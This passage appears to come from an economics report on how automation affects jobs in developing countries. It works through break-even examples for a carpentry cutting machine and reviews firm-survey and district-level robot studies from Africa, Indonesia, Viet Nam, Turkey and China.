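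Owners do not always make this calculation well. Cirera and colleagues asked managers to compare their technology with that of other firms in their country. Those with the simplest methods tended to overrate their own technology, and so may never look into what a machine costs.

The same considerations apply well beyond carpentry. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to assess whether existing technology could feasibly take over a meaningful share of the labour in each of 18,797 tasks, given conditions in each of 124 economies. In low-income economies, 43 per cent of the tasks could be automated under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7 per cent in high-income economies. The automation feasible in low-income economies was mostly of rule-based work, such as routine clerical processing, and only about 5 per cent of it involved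 physical work by machines.

These are a model's judgements, not records of what firms bought. But Garg and colleagues found that their country-specific scores predicted technology use in the World Bank's adoption survey better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries.

### Renting machine time

Five two-person shops, each with 40 hours of cutting a month, could share one machine for a total of 200 hours. At that usage, the machine costs its owner $1.36 an hour, including the loan, and saves a renter $2 of labour an hour. Any hourly rent between those two figures leaves both better off. At $1.70 an hour, a two-person shop would gain $12 a month by renting, but would lose $113 a month if it bought the machine for its own use.

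Small firms in Uganda routinely rent machines. Bassi, Muoio, Porzio and colleagues, in *Achieving Scale Collectively* (2022), surveyed more than 1,000 firms in carpentry, welding and grain milling, and found an active rental market in which carpenters pay nearby workshops for time on large machines. In their model of the firms' decisions, fitted to the survey data, renting substantially increases machine use and productivity because it makes up for some of the problems that keep firms small. The market works best where workshops cluster, because a carpenter who has to hire a truck to move the timber could easily spend more than the $12.

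Renting is also common in farming. Across Brazil, Kenya, Senegal and Viet Nam, an average of 37 per cent of agricultural establishments in the adoption survey rented tractors. In Kenya the share was 55 per cent, and more than a third of those renters used a digital platform. Small farms were more likely to rent a tractor than to own one, but large farms were more likely to use the platforms. Firms can also pay someone else to do a whole stage of production, as 18 per cent of clothing makers in the survey did.

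Rental markets make it harder to measure automation's effect on jobs. In the example, the machine saves 400 hours of labour a month across five workshops, but only one of them owns it. If a researcher compares owners with non-owners, the four renters count as firms that have not automated, even though they need less labour too. The comparison would understate displacement.

### When workers lose from a better tool

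A tool that would save a firm money can go unused because the workers who would use it would earn less. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry, Chaudry and colleagues studied such a case among soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. They designed a metal cutting die that fits more pentagons onto a sheet of artificial leather, about 272 instead of 250, and gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms. Nearly all of the firms stood to gain from the die, but only five were using it after 15 months.

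Most firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down at first. They would have lost pay while the owner kept the savings on material, so they had good reason to tell the owner that the die did not work well. In a second experiment, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in some firms about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they had mastered the new method. Adoption rose significantly, although the number of firms was small.

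The die saves material but does not take over a worker's task, so the experiment does not directly test automation. But workers have even more reason to resist a machine that might cost them their jobs. An owner who relies on two experienced carpenters to judge a new cutter may hear only about its faults. Promising to keep them on and share the savings could persuade them to accept the cutter, but it would also reduce the wage savings that made the machine worth buying.

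### Loans, taxes and size rules

Governments change this calculation whenever they alter the price of machines, credit or labour. The table shows how each of four common policies, on its own, changes it for the $6,000 machine.

| Policy | Hours needed to break even | Gain at 200 hours | Gain at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | +$127 | −$113 |
| Subsidised loan at 1% a month | 89 | +$167 | −$73 |
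| Tax relief worth 20% of the price | 92 | +$162 | −$78 |
| Import duty of 25% on the machine | 144 | +$84 | −$156 |
| Payroll tax of 20% | 91 | +$207 | −$97 |

Under any of these policies, the machine is still not worth buying at 40 hours of cutting a month and still worth buying at 200. The policies change the decision only for shops in between. For example, a five-person shop, which has 100 hours of cutting a month, would lose $23 a month by buying the machine at the market interest rate but gain $17 with the subsidised loan.

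That purchase is unlikely to create jobs in the shop. If wages are 60 per cent of costs, as in the earlier example, a gain of $17 a month lowers the five-person shop's unit cost by only 1 per cent, while the machine saves a fifth of the shop's labour. By the earlier formula, employment would rise only if the price elasticity of demand were above about 22. The ten-person shop would have bought the machine anyway, and the cheaper loan lowers the elasticity it needs from 5.7 to 4.4. Subsidised credit therefore makes hiring more likely at firms that would have automated without it, but adds displacement at the smaller firms that automate because of it.

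The case for subsidised loans is stronger if lenders are overcharging. If the five-person shop is a safe borrower and pays 2 per cent a month only because it has no land title to offer as security, the cheaper loan reflects the machine's real cost more accurately. The purchase is then less wasteful, but the shop still needs a fifth less labour per unit.

A change in China's value-added tax gives some evidence on what happens to employment when equipment becomes cheaper. Firms paid 17 per cent tax on equipment and, unlike the tax on their materials, could not reclaim it. In 2004, the government began letting firms in selected industries in three north-eastern provinces reclaim the equipment tax. Cai and Harrison, in *Industrial Policy in China* (2021), compared those industries with others in the same provinces and with the same industries elsewhere. Employment fell in the industries and provinces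 that got the tax relief, and firms began using more capital per worker.

Liu and Mao, in *How Do Tax Incentives Affect Investment and Productivity?* (2019), estimated that the wider reform raised investment by 38 per cent and productivity by 9 per cent as it spread to the rest of the country. A tax break for equipment can therefore make firms more productive while reducing the number of people they employ.

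Both studies used data on larger industrial firms, and the policy mostly did not reach the smallest ones. China taxes many small businesses at a low flat rate on their sales, and they cannot reclaim tax on their purchases. An unregistered workshop would gain nothing from the tax relief either. Such relief may therefore help large firms undercut small ones.

A payroll tax encourages automation by making labour more expensive. A workshop that pays its staff informally avoids the tax, so a machine saves it less than it saves a registered competitor. A registered workshop can also respond by hiring its next worker off the books, which may be cheaper than buying a machine.

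Rules that apply only above a certain number of workers can encourage or discourage mechanisation. India's Factories Act, which set requirements for safety, working hours and inspections, long applied to workshops with ten or more workers if they used power, or 20 or more if they did not. Amirapu and Gechter, in *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption* (2020), estimated from the sizes of Indian firms that crossing the ten-worker threshold was associated with a 35 per cent rise in labour costs per worker. The owner of a nine-person shop that already used power therefore had a strong reason to meet new orders with a machine rather than a tenth worker. But a 12-person shop that did everything by hand would have come under the Act if it started using a powered cutter, so its owner had a reason not to mechanise. A new labour code that took effect in late 2025 raised the two thresholds to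 20 and 40 workers, so larger workshops now face the same choice.

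## What firm surveys show about technology and hiring

Surveys in developing countries mostly find that firms with new products hire more than other firms, and that firms with new production methods at least do not shrink. The surveys cover thousands of firms, many of them small. But interviewers rarely asked whether a machine had taken over anyone's work, and firms that are already growing are more likely to buy machines.

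### An equation for old and new products

Many of these studies use an equation from Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues (2014), in *Does innovation stimulate employment?*, who applied it to about 20,000 firms in France, Germany, Spain and the UK between 1998 and 2000. It separates the products a firm already made from those it introduced during the period:

employment growth − sales growth of old products = a + b × process innovation + c × sales growth from new products

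Both kinds of sales growth are percentages of the firm's total sales at the start. Process innovation is 1 if the firm introduced a new or much improved way of making or delivering something, and 0 if it did not.

- The coefficient *a* is the change in labour per unit of old-product sales at firms that introduce nothing new. It is usually negative, because firms gradually learn to make the same things with less work.
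- The coefficient *b* is the extra change at firms with a new process. A negative *b* is a sign of the displacement effect.
- The coefficient *c* is the labour that new products need per unit of sales, relative to old ones. At 1 they need the same, and below 1 they need less.

Suppose a workshop with ten workers makes only beds and then introduces cots, which need 20 per cent less labour per unit of sales, so *c* is 0.8. For simplicity, *a* and *b* are zero. After three years, cots bring in sales worth 30 per cent of the shop's original total. If bed sales hold steady, employment grows by 0.8 × 30, or 24 per cent, and the shop has 12.4 workers. If cots replace a fifth of bed sales, employment grows by only 4 per cent. If cots replace an equal value of bed sales, employment falls by 6 per cent. The shop avoids losing jobs only if cot sales are at least 25 per cent larger than the bed sales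 they replace.

A *c* of 0.8 can mean that a cot takes less work than a bed, or that both take the same time but the cot sells for 25 per cent more.

The process coefficient *b* does not show whether a firm hired or dismissed anyone. When a new machine makes old products cheaper and they sell better, the left side of the equation subtracts that sales growth from employment growth. In the earlier example of a ten-worker shop with a cutter, very elastic demand raised revenue by 28 per cent and employment by 12 per cent, so the left side is −16. With less elastic demand, revenue rose by 4 per cent and employment fell by 9 per cent, so it is −13. Both shops would lower *b* by a similar amount, although one hired and the other shrank. To find the net employment effect, a researcher also needs to know how much of the sales growth the machine caused.

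In a 2008 version of the paper, Harrison and colleagues found that process innovation saved labour in British and German manufacturing, but they found no such effect in Spanish manufacturing or in services. They suggest that Spanish firms may have passed on more of their savings as lower prices, which reduce the value of sales and so hide part of the labour saving. Most of the displacement in the four countries came from ordinary productivity growth in old products, and they found that the jobs from new products more than made up for it.

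### Automation without job losses, but with fewer new jobs

Cirera and Sabetti (2016), in *The effects of innovation on employment in developing countries*, applied this model to more than 15,000 firms in 53 countries across Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Most of the interviews took place in 2013 or 2014. Managers also reported how many people they had employed three years earlier.

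New products needed at least as much labour per unit of sales as old ones, so *c* was at least 1. The effect was largest in Africa, and in the version published in 2019, Cirera and Sabetti report that it weakens as income per head rises. In a poor country, a new product is often a small variation on an old one, so a workshop makes it with the same tools and kind of worker.

Cirera and Sabetti also separately examined process innovations that automated production, which few other studies do. These did not reduce employment in the short run, but there was some evidence that automation reduced the number of jobs that came with new sales. In the cot example, if automation lowered *c* from 1 to 0.8, the workshop would hire 2.4 people to make cots instead of three. The owner could still truthfully report that the machine eliminated no jobs, because nobody would be dismissed.

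Surprisingly, automation did not reduce employment per unit of old sales. If machines had taken over a lot of work, this ratio should have fallen, unless prices fell just as far, which is unlikely because wages are only part of a firm's costs. So the typical automated process in these surveys probably saved little labour, or too little to detect among the other differences between firms. That would fit the World Bank's technology survey, in which firms often owned advanced equipment but did most of their work with something simpler.

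Nurillaev (2025), in *Effects of Technological Change on Employment and Trade in Developing Economies*, reached similar conclusions using data on 17,103 firms in 53 developing countries. New products were the main source of job growth, especially in services, and new processes had little effect either way. The confirmation is only partly independent because the data come from the 2013 round of the same World Bank surveys. Nurillaev's new finding is that, among manufacturers, new products led to more hiring at firms with few competitors than at firms with many. One possible reason is that rivals soon copy a successful product. If so, a small workshop on a street of furniture makers should expect less growth from a new design than these averages suggest.

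In the technology survey, Cirera and colleagues found that firms generally kept the same number of workers when they adopted a new technology, but that firms with better technology had increased employment more. One possible explanation is that firms keep their staff at first and hire later, as sales grow. Another is that well-run firms buy better technology and would have grown without it.

The firms with more sophisticated technology had not changed their share of low-skilled workers. They paid higher wages, but their pay was more unequal. Technology in some business functions was more strongly linked to job growth than technology in others, so the overall score is a poor guide to any one technology.

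### A less encouraging review

Ugur and Mitra (2017), in *Technology adoption and employment in less developed countries*, reviewed 55 studies of low-income and lower-middle-income countries published between 1970 and 2015. They found no significant effect of new technology on total employment. The gains they found were for skilled workers or came from new products. They concluded that policy statements about technology and jobs in these countries have been too optimistic.

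The review and the firm surveys mostly cover different things. About half of the review's 55 studies are about farming, and only one is about services. Most of its evidence on new products is about high-yield seeds. Its statistical part combines 181 estimates from only 12 studies. Results were less favourable on farms, in the poorest countries and in data from after 2001.

The farm studies are still useful because they show what happened when a small business mechanised but could not expand. Mechanisation alone tended to reduce work on the farm, but it tended to increase work when the farmer also took on more land and hired outside labour. New irrigation and fertiliser were more likely to add work, perhaps because they raise the harvest without taking over anyone's task. Ugur and Mitra found very few studies of individual manufacturers. Two of these, one on a pair of Nigerian companies and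 one on Ghanaian shoemakers, found that new products created more jobs when poorer customers bought them.

### Two papers with the same African estimates

Researchers studying Africa agree fairly well about how new products affect employment, but much less about the effect of new processes. Avenyo, Konte and Mohnen (2019), in *The employment impact of product innovations in sub-Saharan Africa*, found that new products raised total employment. Keraga, Lööf and Stephan (2024), in *Innovation and employment in sub-Saharan Africa*, review that paper and others by Okumu and colleagues, Gyeke-Dako and colleagues, Medase and Wyrwich, and Naidoo and colleagues, and add their own estimates.

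| Study | Firms | Jobs and new products | Jobs and new processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avenyo and colleagues | Five countries, 2013 | More | Not estimated |
| Okumu and colleagues | 6,400 manufacturers in 27 countries, 2011–17 | More | More |
| Gyeke-Dako and colleagues | 428 manufacturers in Ghana, 2015 | More | No clear effect |
| Medase and Wyrwich | 1,359 firms in Nigeria, 2005–10 | More in manufacturing, fewer in services | More |
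| Naidoo and colleagues | 1,698 firms in South Africa, 2005–16 | More | More, and a larger effect |
| Keraga and colleagues | Six countries, 2003–19 | More | Weak evidence of more |

In *Does innovation stimulate employment in Africa?*, Keraga and Stephan (2023) studied the same six countries as the study in the last row (Cameroon, Kenya, Mali, Niger, Rwanda and Zambia) and concluded that new processes clearly create jobs. Three months later, with Lööf as a co-author, they called the evidence weak.

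The estimates did not change between the two papers, which use the same 7,736 survey responses and report identical tables of results. In the preferred comparison, firms with a new process had about 19 per cent more permanent workers. If new processes had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance a little less than one time in ten. Keraga and Stephan treated that as good enough, while the 2024 paper describes it as the lowest acceptable standard. For all workers, including temporary ones, the estimate is about 15 per cent, but it is too uncertain to rule out zero in either paper. The change of mind was also incomplete, since Keraga and colleagues still write in the introduction to the 2024 paper that both kinds of innovation raise employment.

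The later description is the better one. The range of plausible effects on permanent jobs runs from a loss of 2 per cent to a gain of 44 per cent, and for all jobs from a loss of 6 per cent to a gain of 42 per cent. The estimate also depends heavily on which firms the researchers compare:

| Comparison | Permanent workers | All workers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with a new process against firms without | +36% | +39% |
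| The same firm at different dates | +8% | +7% |
| The same firm at different dates, matched sample | +19% | +15% |

Only the first row is statistically strong, but it is the least convincing comparison because the firms with new processes may always have been larger. Most of the gap disappears when each firm is compared with itself over time. However, those comparisons rely on the few firms that responded more than once. The 3,990 responses behind the middle row come from 3,398 firms, so at most about 600 firms did so.

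The matching is also a problem because Keraga and colleagues paired innovators with other firms that had similar sales, capital and size after the innovation. If a new machine doubled a workshop's sales, they would compare that workshop with one that already sold as much. This removes some of the growth the machine caused, so it could understate the productivity effect.

Both papers also report that firms gain workers when more firms in their industry innovate, and Keraga and Stephan see this as evidence that innovators do not take business from rivals. The estimated effect is implausibly large: in the matched sample, if the share of process innovators in an industry rose by ten percentage points, employment at a firm there would rise by about 44 per cent. A more likely explanation is that many firms in a booming industry both innovate and hire.

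### Skilled and unskilled workers

In *Innovation Heterogeneity and Employment Structure in Sub-Saharan African Firms*, Asiamah, Radicic and colleagues (2026) found that firms that introduced new processes had relatively many unskilled workers. We would expect the opposite if those processes mainly replaced routine manual work. The researchers used surveys from 2013 and 2014 of 5,092 firms in ten countries. About 61 per cent of the firms had between 5 and 20 workers. They matched innovators with similar firms and compared how many workers of each kind they employed.

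| Type of innovation | Permanent workers | Skilled workers | Unskilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New process | +25% | +21% | +41% |
| New product | +13% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| New way of organising the firm | +23% | +17% | No clear difference |
| Small improvements | +28% | +24% | +42% |
| Product new to the firm's market | No clear difference | +18% | No clear difference |

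The margins of error for the 21 and 41 per cent figures overlap, so the two differences could be the same size, and the gap does not establish that new processes favour unskilled workers. The figures also compare firms at a single date, so they do not show that anyone was hired after the new process arrived. Asiamah and colleagues call them differences, not effects. They matched firms partly by size band, so a firm that grew from 15 workers to 30 would be compared with medium-sized firms, which hides some of its growth.

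The paper's results for total employment are best ignored. They imply that the largest firm in the sample had 1.4 million workers.

Asiamah and colleagues' explanation for the unskilled jobs is that many new processes in the region are not automation. Firms use their existing equipment better, rearrange the work or improve deliveries. A workshop that removes a bottleneck this way can make more furniture with the same labour-intensive methods, and it needs more people to do so. The finding is encouraging about better-run workshops, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they automated.

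Small improvements were associated with more workers of every kind, while products new to the market were associated only with more skilled workers. A firm can make slightly better beds with the people it has, but it may need a designer to make something its town has never seen. The innovation categories overlap, though, since a firm could report more than one.

### Growing firms, failed firms and missing firms

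Before any adjustment, innovators in the six-country data averaged 61 permanent workers, compared with 41 at other firms. Larger firms and firms growing for other reasons can more easily pay for new technology.

Firm surveys can link a machine to job growth even when it has no effect on jobs, if firms that would have grown anyway are more likely to buy it. In a hypothetical group of 20 workshops with ten workers each, ten win a large order and grow by 20 per cent, whether or not they buy a cutter, and the other ten do not grow. Six of the winners and two of the others buy a cutter. Average growth is 15 per cent among the eight buyers and about 7 per cent among the other 12 workshops. Interviewing the same workshops twice would not solve this problem, because the order and the cutter arrived in the same period.

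Surveys can make a different error when they leave out firms that have closed. In a hypothetical example, twenty workshops have ten workers each, and ten of the workshops borrow money for cutters. Three of the borrowers cannot repay and close, while the other seven grow to 12 workers. Among the ten workshops without cutters, one closes and nine grow to 11 workers. A later survey of the surviving workshops would show growth of 20 per cent among those with cutters and 10 per cent among the rest. With the closures included, employment fell by 16 per cent in the first group and by 1 per cent in the second. The error could also go the other way, if firms with old equipment are more likely to close.

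Keraga and Stephan report that employment at African firms with fewer than 20 workers grew by about 14 per cent over three years on average, but the median small firm did not grow. Both figures come from managers of firms that were still in business when surveyed, so they leave out jobs lost at firms that had closed.

The World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, the source of most of these results, cover only firms with at least five workers, which can also distort the results for small firms. A workshop that automates and shrinks from seven workers to four drops out of the surveys, while one that grows from four to seven enters them. The surveys also leave out unregistered firms, and results for registered firms do not easily apply to them. In Senegal, Cirera and colleagues found that formal firms used much more sophisticated technology than informal ones.

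The last problem is that "process innovation", like "technology", covers both automation and other changes, so a study could report a job gain even if every machine in it eliminated jobs. Okumu and colleagues' results are even harder to interpret because their measure, spending on research and development (R&D), did not separate new products from new processes, according to Keraga and Stephan.

No single research design solves all of these problems.

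| Design | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Matching similar firms | Adopters are larger, older or export more | Adopters may have better managers or new orders |
| Interviewing the same firm repeatedly | Lasting differences, such as a skilled owner | Orders that arrive along with the machine, and closures |
| Instrumental variables | Growth that leads firms to innovate | Finding a suitable instrument |
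| Tracing firms that closed | Survivor bias | Why firms adopted the technology |
| Including informal firms and microenterprises | Missing firms | Why firms adopted the technology |
| Asking which tasks a machine took over | Mixing automation with other changes | Why firms adopted the technology |
| Randomised trials | Growth that leads firms to adopt | Closures, unless researchers trace them |

An instrumental variable makes a firm more likely to innovate but affects its hiring in no other way, and such variables are hard to find. Cirera and Sabetti used R&D spending as an instrument to predict sales of new products. Keraga and Stephan object that few African firms spend anything on R&D, so it can explain little of their innovation. A firm that expects to grow may both spend more on R&D and hire more people, in which case the instrument has the same flaw as the original comparison.

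The separate question about automation is the strongest part of Cirera and Sabetti's study, because it deals with a problem that better statistics cannot fix. But the study covers only registered firms that survived, and those firms chose whether to automate. A randomised trial would remove that choice by offering the same machine to some workshops and not others. To count the jobs correctly, researchers would have to go back to every workshop in both groups, including the ones that had closed.

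## Robots and jobs in Indonesia, Viet Nam, Turkey and China

Most researchers who study industrial robots count jobs across a whole district, so their figures include jobs lost at firms that closed. In Indonesia, Viet Nam and Turkey, they found that jobs grew more in districts more exposed to robots, at least in manufacturing. In China, exposed workers became less likely to have a job. Large factories own most of the robots, so the studies are mainly useful for showing what happens to small firms when large ones nearby automate.

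### Estimating the effect of robots on a district

The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, but not by district. Researchers therefore predict each district's robot use from the industries it started with, a method that Acemoglu and Restrepo developed for the United States:

robot exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the district's workers at the start × robots per thousand workers in that industry nationally)

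Suppose two districts, North and South, have 100,000 workers each. Electronics factories employ 10 per cent of the workers in North and 2 per cent in South. Over six years, electronics firms nationwide install 20 robots per thousand workers, and other industries install none. Exposure rises by 2 robots per thousand workers in North (0.10 × 20) and by 0.4 in South (0.02 × 20).

If employment grows by 20 per cent in North and 12 per cent in South, a gap of 8 percentage points in growth goes with a gap of 1.6 in exposure. The estimated effect is 5 per cent more employment for each extra robot per thousand workers. But the estimate depends only on the gap, so very different national outcomes can produce it:

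| What happened | North | South | Both districts | Estimated effect per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both districts grew | +20,000 | +12,000 | +32,000 | +5% |
| Workers moved from South to North | +4,000 | −4,000 | 0 | +5% |
| Both districts shrank | −2,000 | −10,000 | −12,000 | +5% |

A positive estimate therefore means that exposed districts did better than others, not that robots added jobs in the country as a whole.

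As in the firm surveys, a boom could lead firms both to buy robots and to hire. Researchers therefore use robot adoption abroad as an instrumental variable. They recalculate each district's exposure using the robots that the same industries installed in other countries, and keep only the part of domestic adoption that this predicts. A boom in Vietnamese electronics should not make German factories buy robots, but a fall in robot prices would affect both countries. A worldwide electronics boom would still distort the results, so Calì and Presidente also adjust for growth in each industry's world exports.

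### Indonesian factories and their suppliers

Indonesia imported about 350 robots a year until 2009 and almost 3,000 in 2015. Calì and Presidente's data for 2008 to 2015 do not show which plants had robots, so they estimated each plant's exposure. They multiplied its industry's robot imports per thousand workers by the share of the plant's workers who had a secondary education in 2006. In Indonesia, workers with that level of schooling hold most of the jobs that robots can do. Plants with higher exposure invested more in machinery, which supports the method, although the machinery may not have been robots.

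The table shows the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers on a plant with an average share of secondary-educated workers.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Sales | +2.5% |
| Purchases from Indonesian suppliers | +4% |
| Exports as a share of sales | +0.2 percentage points |
| All workers | −0.4% |
| Production workers | −1.4% |
| Other staff | +3% |
| Labour's share of value added | −3 percentage points |

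One robot per thousand workers is a large change, since the average in the sample was 0.18. Sales grew while the workforce barely changed, and jobs shifted from factory work to office work. The small fall in total employment is not reliable, because it disappears when Calì and Presidente measure exposure differently or calculate the margin of error another way.

The estimated effect also changes sign once Calì and Presidente account for suppliers. Suppose a car-parts plant buys robots and keeps its 100 workers, but its extra orders allow a plant without robots to hire two people. Comparing the two plants would suggest that robots had eliminated two jobs, although nobody had lost one. Calì and Presidente therefore added a measure of robot use among each plant's customers. The estimated effect on the exposed plant itself then became a gain of between 1 and 2 per cent, and 1 per cent in a later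 version of the study. The effect on jobs at the factories that automated was probably small in either direction.

Suppliers that had not automated themselves seem to have gained more jobs, presumably because they needed more people to fill the extra orders. This result is statistically significant only when Calì and Presidente use foreign robot adoption as an instrument.

Labour's share of value added fell by about 3 percentage points because output grew faster than the wage bill. This estimate is rough because the data include some implausible values, such as a plant whose wages were 481 times its value added. The task-based model predicts such a fall. Profits appeared to rise, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. In exposed districts, the extra pay workers earned for each year of schooling increased.

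The district results are more favourable to jobs than the plant results. In districts where exposure rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) more than average, manufacturing employment grew about 6 per cent more and services employment about 3 per cent more. Employment in farming and mining was about 9 per cent lower, and the change in total employment was not statistically significant. Many of the new factory and service workers may therefore have come from farms or mines. These figures count only wage employees, so they leave out most microenterprises.

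In the later version, Calì and Presidente also tested whether the benefits shrink as automation spreads. They grouped plants by their initial exposure to robots and estimated the effect on jobs in each group. The effect was positive for most plants but weaker above the eighth decile, and they could not distinguish it from zero among the most exposed tenth. Productivity gains followed a similar pattern.

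Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but so could differences between industries. The most exposed plants were probably concentrated in a few industries, such as cars and rubber, where demand may have been less elastic or robots may have done different work. Comparing a plant's first robots with its later ones would be a more convincing test, but it requires records of what each plant bought.

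### Growth around Viet Nam's electronics factories

Viet Nam had almost no robots in 2011. By 2022 it had about eight per thousand manufacturing workers, close to the level in Malaysia and Thailand. Arias and colleagues compared 680 districts between 2014 and 2020, using surveys that included informal workers and the self-employed. They found that one more robot per thousand workers raised a district's employment by about 6 to 9 per cent and average wages by 2 to 4 per cent.

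The lower figures cover all districts, and the higher ones leave out the seven most exposed. With all districts included, the employment effect is only weakly significant and the wage effect could be due to chance. The share of working-age people with a job did not change, because people moved in about as fast as employment grew.

A 6 per cent rise for each extra robot per thousand workers means 60 more workers per robot. A single robot arm is unlikely to create that many jobs, but a new electronics plant could if it brought robots, assembly workers and customers for local cafés together. Foreign companies were moving production from China to Viet Nam during these years, and electronics and electrical equipment account for about 85 per cent of the variation behind the estimates. The districts most exposed to robots were therefore also the most likely to get new factories.

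Arias and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Leaving out either electronics or electrical equipment, two industries that a move of production from China could have affected, does not shrink the estimates. Adjusting for foreign firms and special economic zones also changes little, but these adjustments mostly use conditions at the start of the period, before many of the factories arrived. When the researchers adjust for trends between 2011 and 2014, the employment effect across all districts falls from 6 per cent to about 3 per cent and loses statistical significance, although it remains around 6 per cent without the seven most exposed districts. Exposed districts probably gained jobs, but 6 to 9 per cent seems too large a gain to attribute to robots.

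The gains went mainly to people with more education. Formal wage employment among people with only primary schooling fell by about 15 per cent for each extra robot per thousand workers. These losses were concentrated in routine manual jobs. Some of these workers took informal jobs, and others left the district. Men gained formal jobs, while women moved more into informal wage work and self-employment.

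Arias and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2022 robots added about 255,000 formal jobs for graduates (margin of error 39,000 to 471,000) and displaced 66,800 low-skilled formal workers (15,000 to 119,000). These estimates compare more exposed districts with an average one, and their margins of error are wide.

Employment also shifted between types of firm. One more robot per thousand workers raised foreign-owned firms' share of employment by 1.3 percentage points and lowered the share at domestic private firms, excluding family businesses, by the same amount. The public sector's share did not change. Without the seven most exposed districts, the foreign firms' gain is 1.9 points, but the fall at domestic firms is no longer statistically significant.

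Domestic firms can lose employment share without losing many jobs. In 2020, 177 of every 1,000 workers were at domestic private firms and 74 were at foreign ones. If total employment grew from 1,000 to 1,060 and the shares changed as estimated, domestic firms would have 174 workers and foreign firms 92. Employment elsewhere would grow by 45, mostly in family businesses, self-employment, farming or the public sector.

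Data on registered firms also suggest that much of the growth happened elsewhere. Between 2011 and 2019, one more robot per thousand workers went with the following changes in a district's registered firms:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Value added | +2.6 to 2.9% |
| Employment | +0.9 to 1.0% |
| Exports | about +8% |
| Imports | +10 to 14% |

Employment at these firms grew by about 1 per cent, far less than in the surveys of workers, though the years and methods differ. It grew in construction and professional services as well as in manufacturing. It did not grow at registered shops and other trading firms, and did not clearly grow in personal services.

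Robots also seem to have affected nearby districts. For each extra robot per thousand workers within 30 kilometres, self-employment and family work rose by about 12 per cent and average wages by about 4 per cent, with no clear change in total employment. Neighbouring districts tend to have similar industries, so it is hard to separate the effect of a district's own robots from the effect of robots in neighbouring districts.

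### Workers in Turkey and China

A district can gain jobs after robots arrive even as existing workers lose theirs. Aytun, Kılıcaslan and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Employment and Wages*, studied districts and individual workers in Turkey between 2014 and 2021. One more robot per thousand workers raised a district's employment by about 3 per cent and its manufacturing employment by about 7 per cent, with no clear effect on wages. They used social security records, so a move from a factory to an unregistered workshop would count as a job loss.

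Robots in the car industry account for the employment gain in Turkish districts, so a good decade for carmakers could explain part of it. Robots in other industries had no clear effect on total employment and were associated with lower employment outside manufacturing.

Aytun and colleagues also followed 2.8 million people who had worked in manufacturing in 2014. Those in industries that adopted more robots worked fewer days over the following years, mainly because they spent less time at their original employer and did not make up the difference elsewhere. On average, though, they earned more in total. People who changed both employer and occupation gained the most. Some workers may have lost both work and pay despite the higher average, but the results do not show that most became poorer.

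The results for individual workers are less certain than they would normally be with 2.8 million observations. Exposure varies only by industry, so the study in effect compares a small number of industries, and its margins of error do not account for this. The units are also unclear, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

If existing workers lost days of work while their districts gained jobs, the new jobs must have gone largely to other people. District employment rose most among people aged 18 to 34, with no clear gain among those aged 55 to 64. Non-manufacturing firms that already existed in 2014 did not clearly add jobs, so Aytun and colleagues suggest that newer firms may have hired the extra workers.

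Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, also followed individuals, using a Chinese household survey that interviewed the same people every two years from 2010 to 2016. When a city's robot exposure rose by one standard deviation, its residents' chance of having a job fell by 5 percentage points, or about 7 per cent. Hourly pay fell by 8 per cent. People who kept their jobs worked 8 per cent longer, so annual earnings did not change significantly.

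The losses fell mainly on less educated workers, and were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers. Younger people took more technical training, and older people retired earlier. An earlier version of the study, *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), found that household borrowing rose by 10 per cent while spending held steady. Some families seem to have borrowed to get through the loss of work, which annual earnings alone would not show.

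### Why the Chinese results are worse

The studies count different people, which explains some of the disagreement.

| Country and years | Who was counted | Result where exposure was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2008–15 | Wage employees in a district | More manufacturing jobs, no clear change overall |
| Viet Nam, 2014–20 | All workers in a district | More jobs, but no rise in the employment rate |
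| Turkey, 2014–21 | Registered workers in a district | More jobs, linked to car-industry robots |
| Turkey, 2014–21 | People in manufacturing in 2014 | Fewer days of work, higher earnings |
| China, 2010–16 | The same people over time | Fewer people in work, lower hourly pay |

When a graduate moves to a Vietnamese factory town for work, the district's job count rises, but a study that follows the town's existing residents would not include that job. This difference in method cannot be the whole explanation, because Calì and Presidente cite earlier research on China that also found job losses when it compared local areas.

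Export demand could help explain the gains in Viet Nam, where the four industries with the most robots produced 41.5 per cent of exports in 2022. Exports rose with robot exposure, which would happen if lower costs won foreign orders, but also if exporters had simply built new factories. Arias and colleagues did not measure the price elasticity of demand. In Indonesia, the effect on exports was small. The estimates imply that only about a fifth of the extra sales were exports at a plant exporting the average 12 per cent of its sales. China is also a major exporter, so access to foreign customers does not by itself protect workers.

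The stage of automation has somewhat better support, with evidence both within and between countries. In 2011, Indonesia had 0.018 robots per thousand workers across the economy, compared with 0.1 in China. In Viet Nam, the estimated effect on employment rises from 6 per cent to about 16 per cent when Arias and colleagues leave out the 30 most exposed districts, which suggests weaker gains where there are more robots. But the margins of error are wide, and those 30 districts include large industrial centres that may differ in other ways. By 2020, average exposure in Viet Nam had risen slightly above the world average, and the estimates were still positive. Exposed districts therefore seem able to gain jobs even in a country where robots are not rare.

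Labour mobility affects where jobs appear but explains less well how many there are. Skilled workers moved to Viet Nam's exposed districts and helped factories expand, while some low-skilled workers left. The opposite may have happened in China. A news report reposted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Giuntella as saying that fewer migrants arrive where robot adoption is higher. But low migration could be a result of job losses rather than their cause, because migrants may stay away when factories stop hiring. In Indonesia, manufacturing employment rose even though only 5 per cent of workers had jobs outside their home district in 2010, so job growth evidently does not require easy movement between districts.

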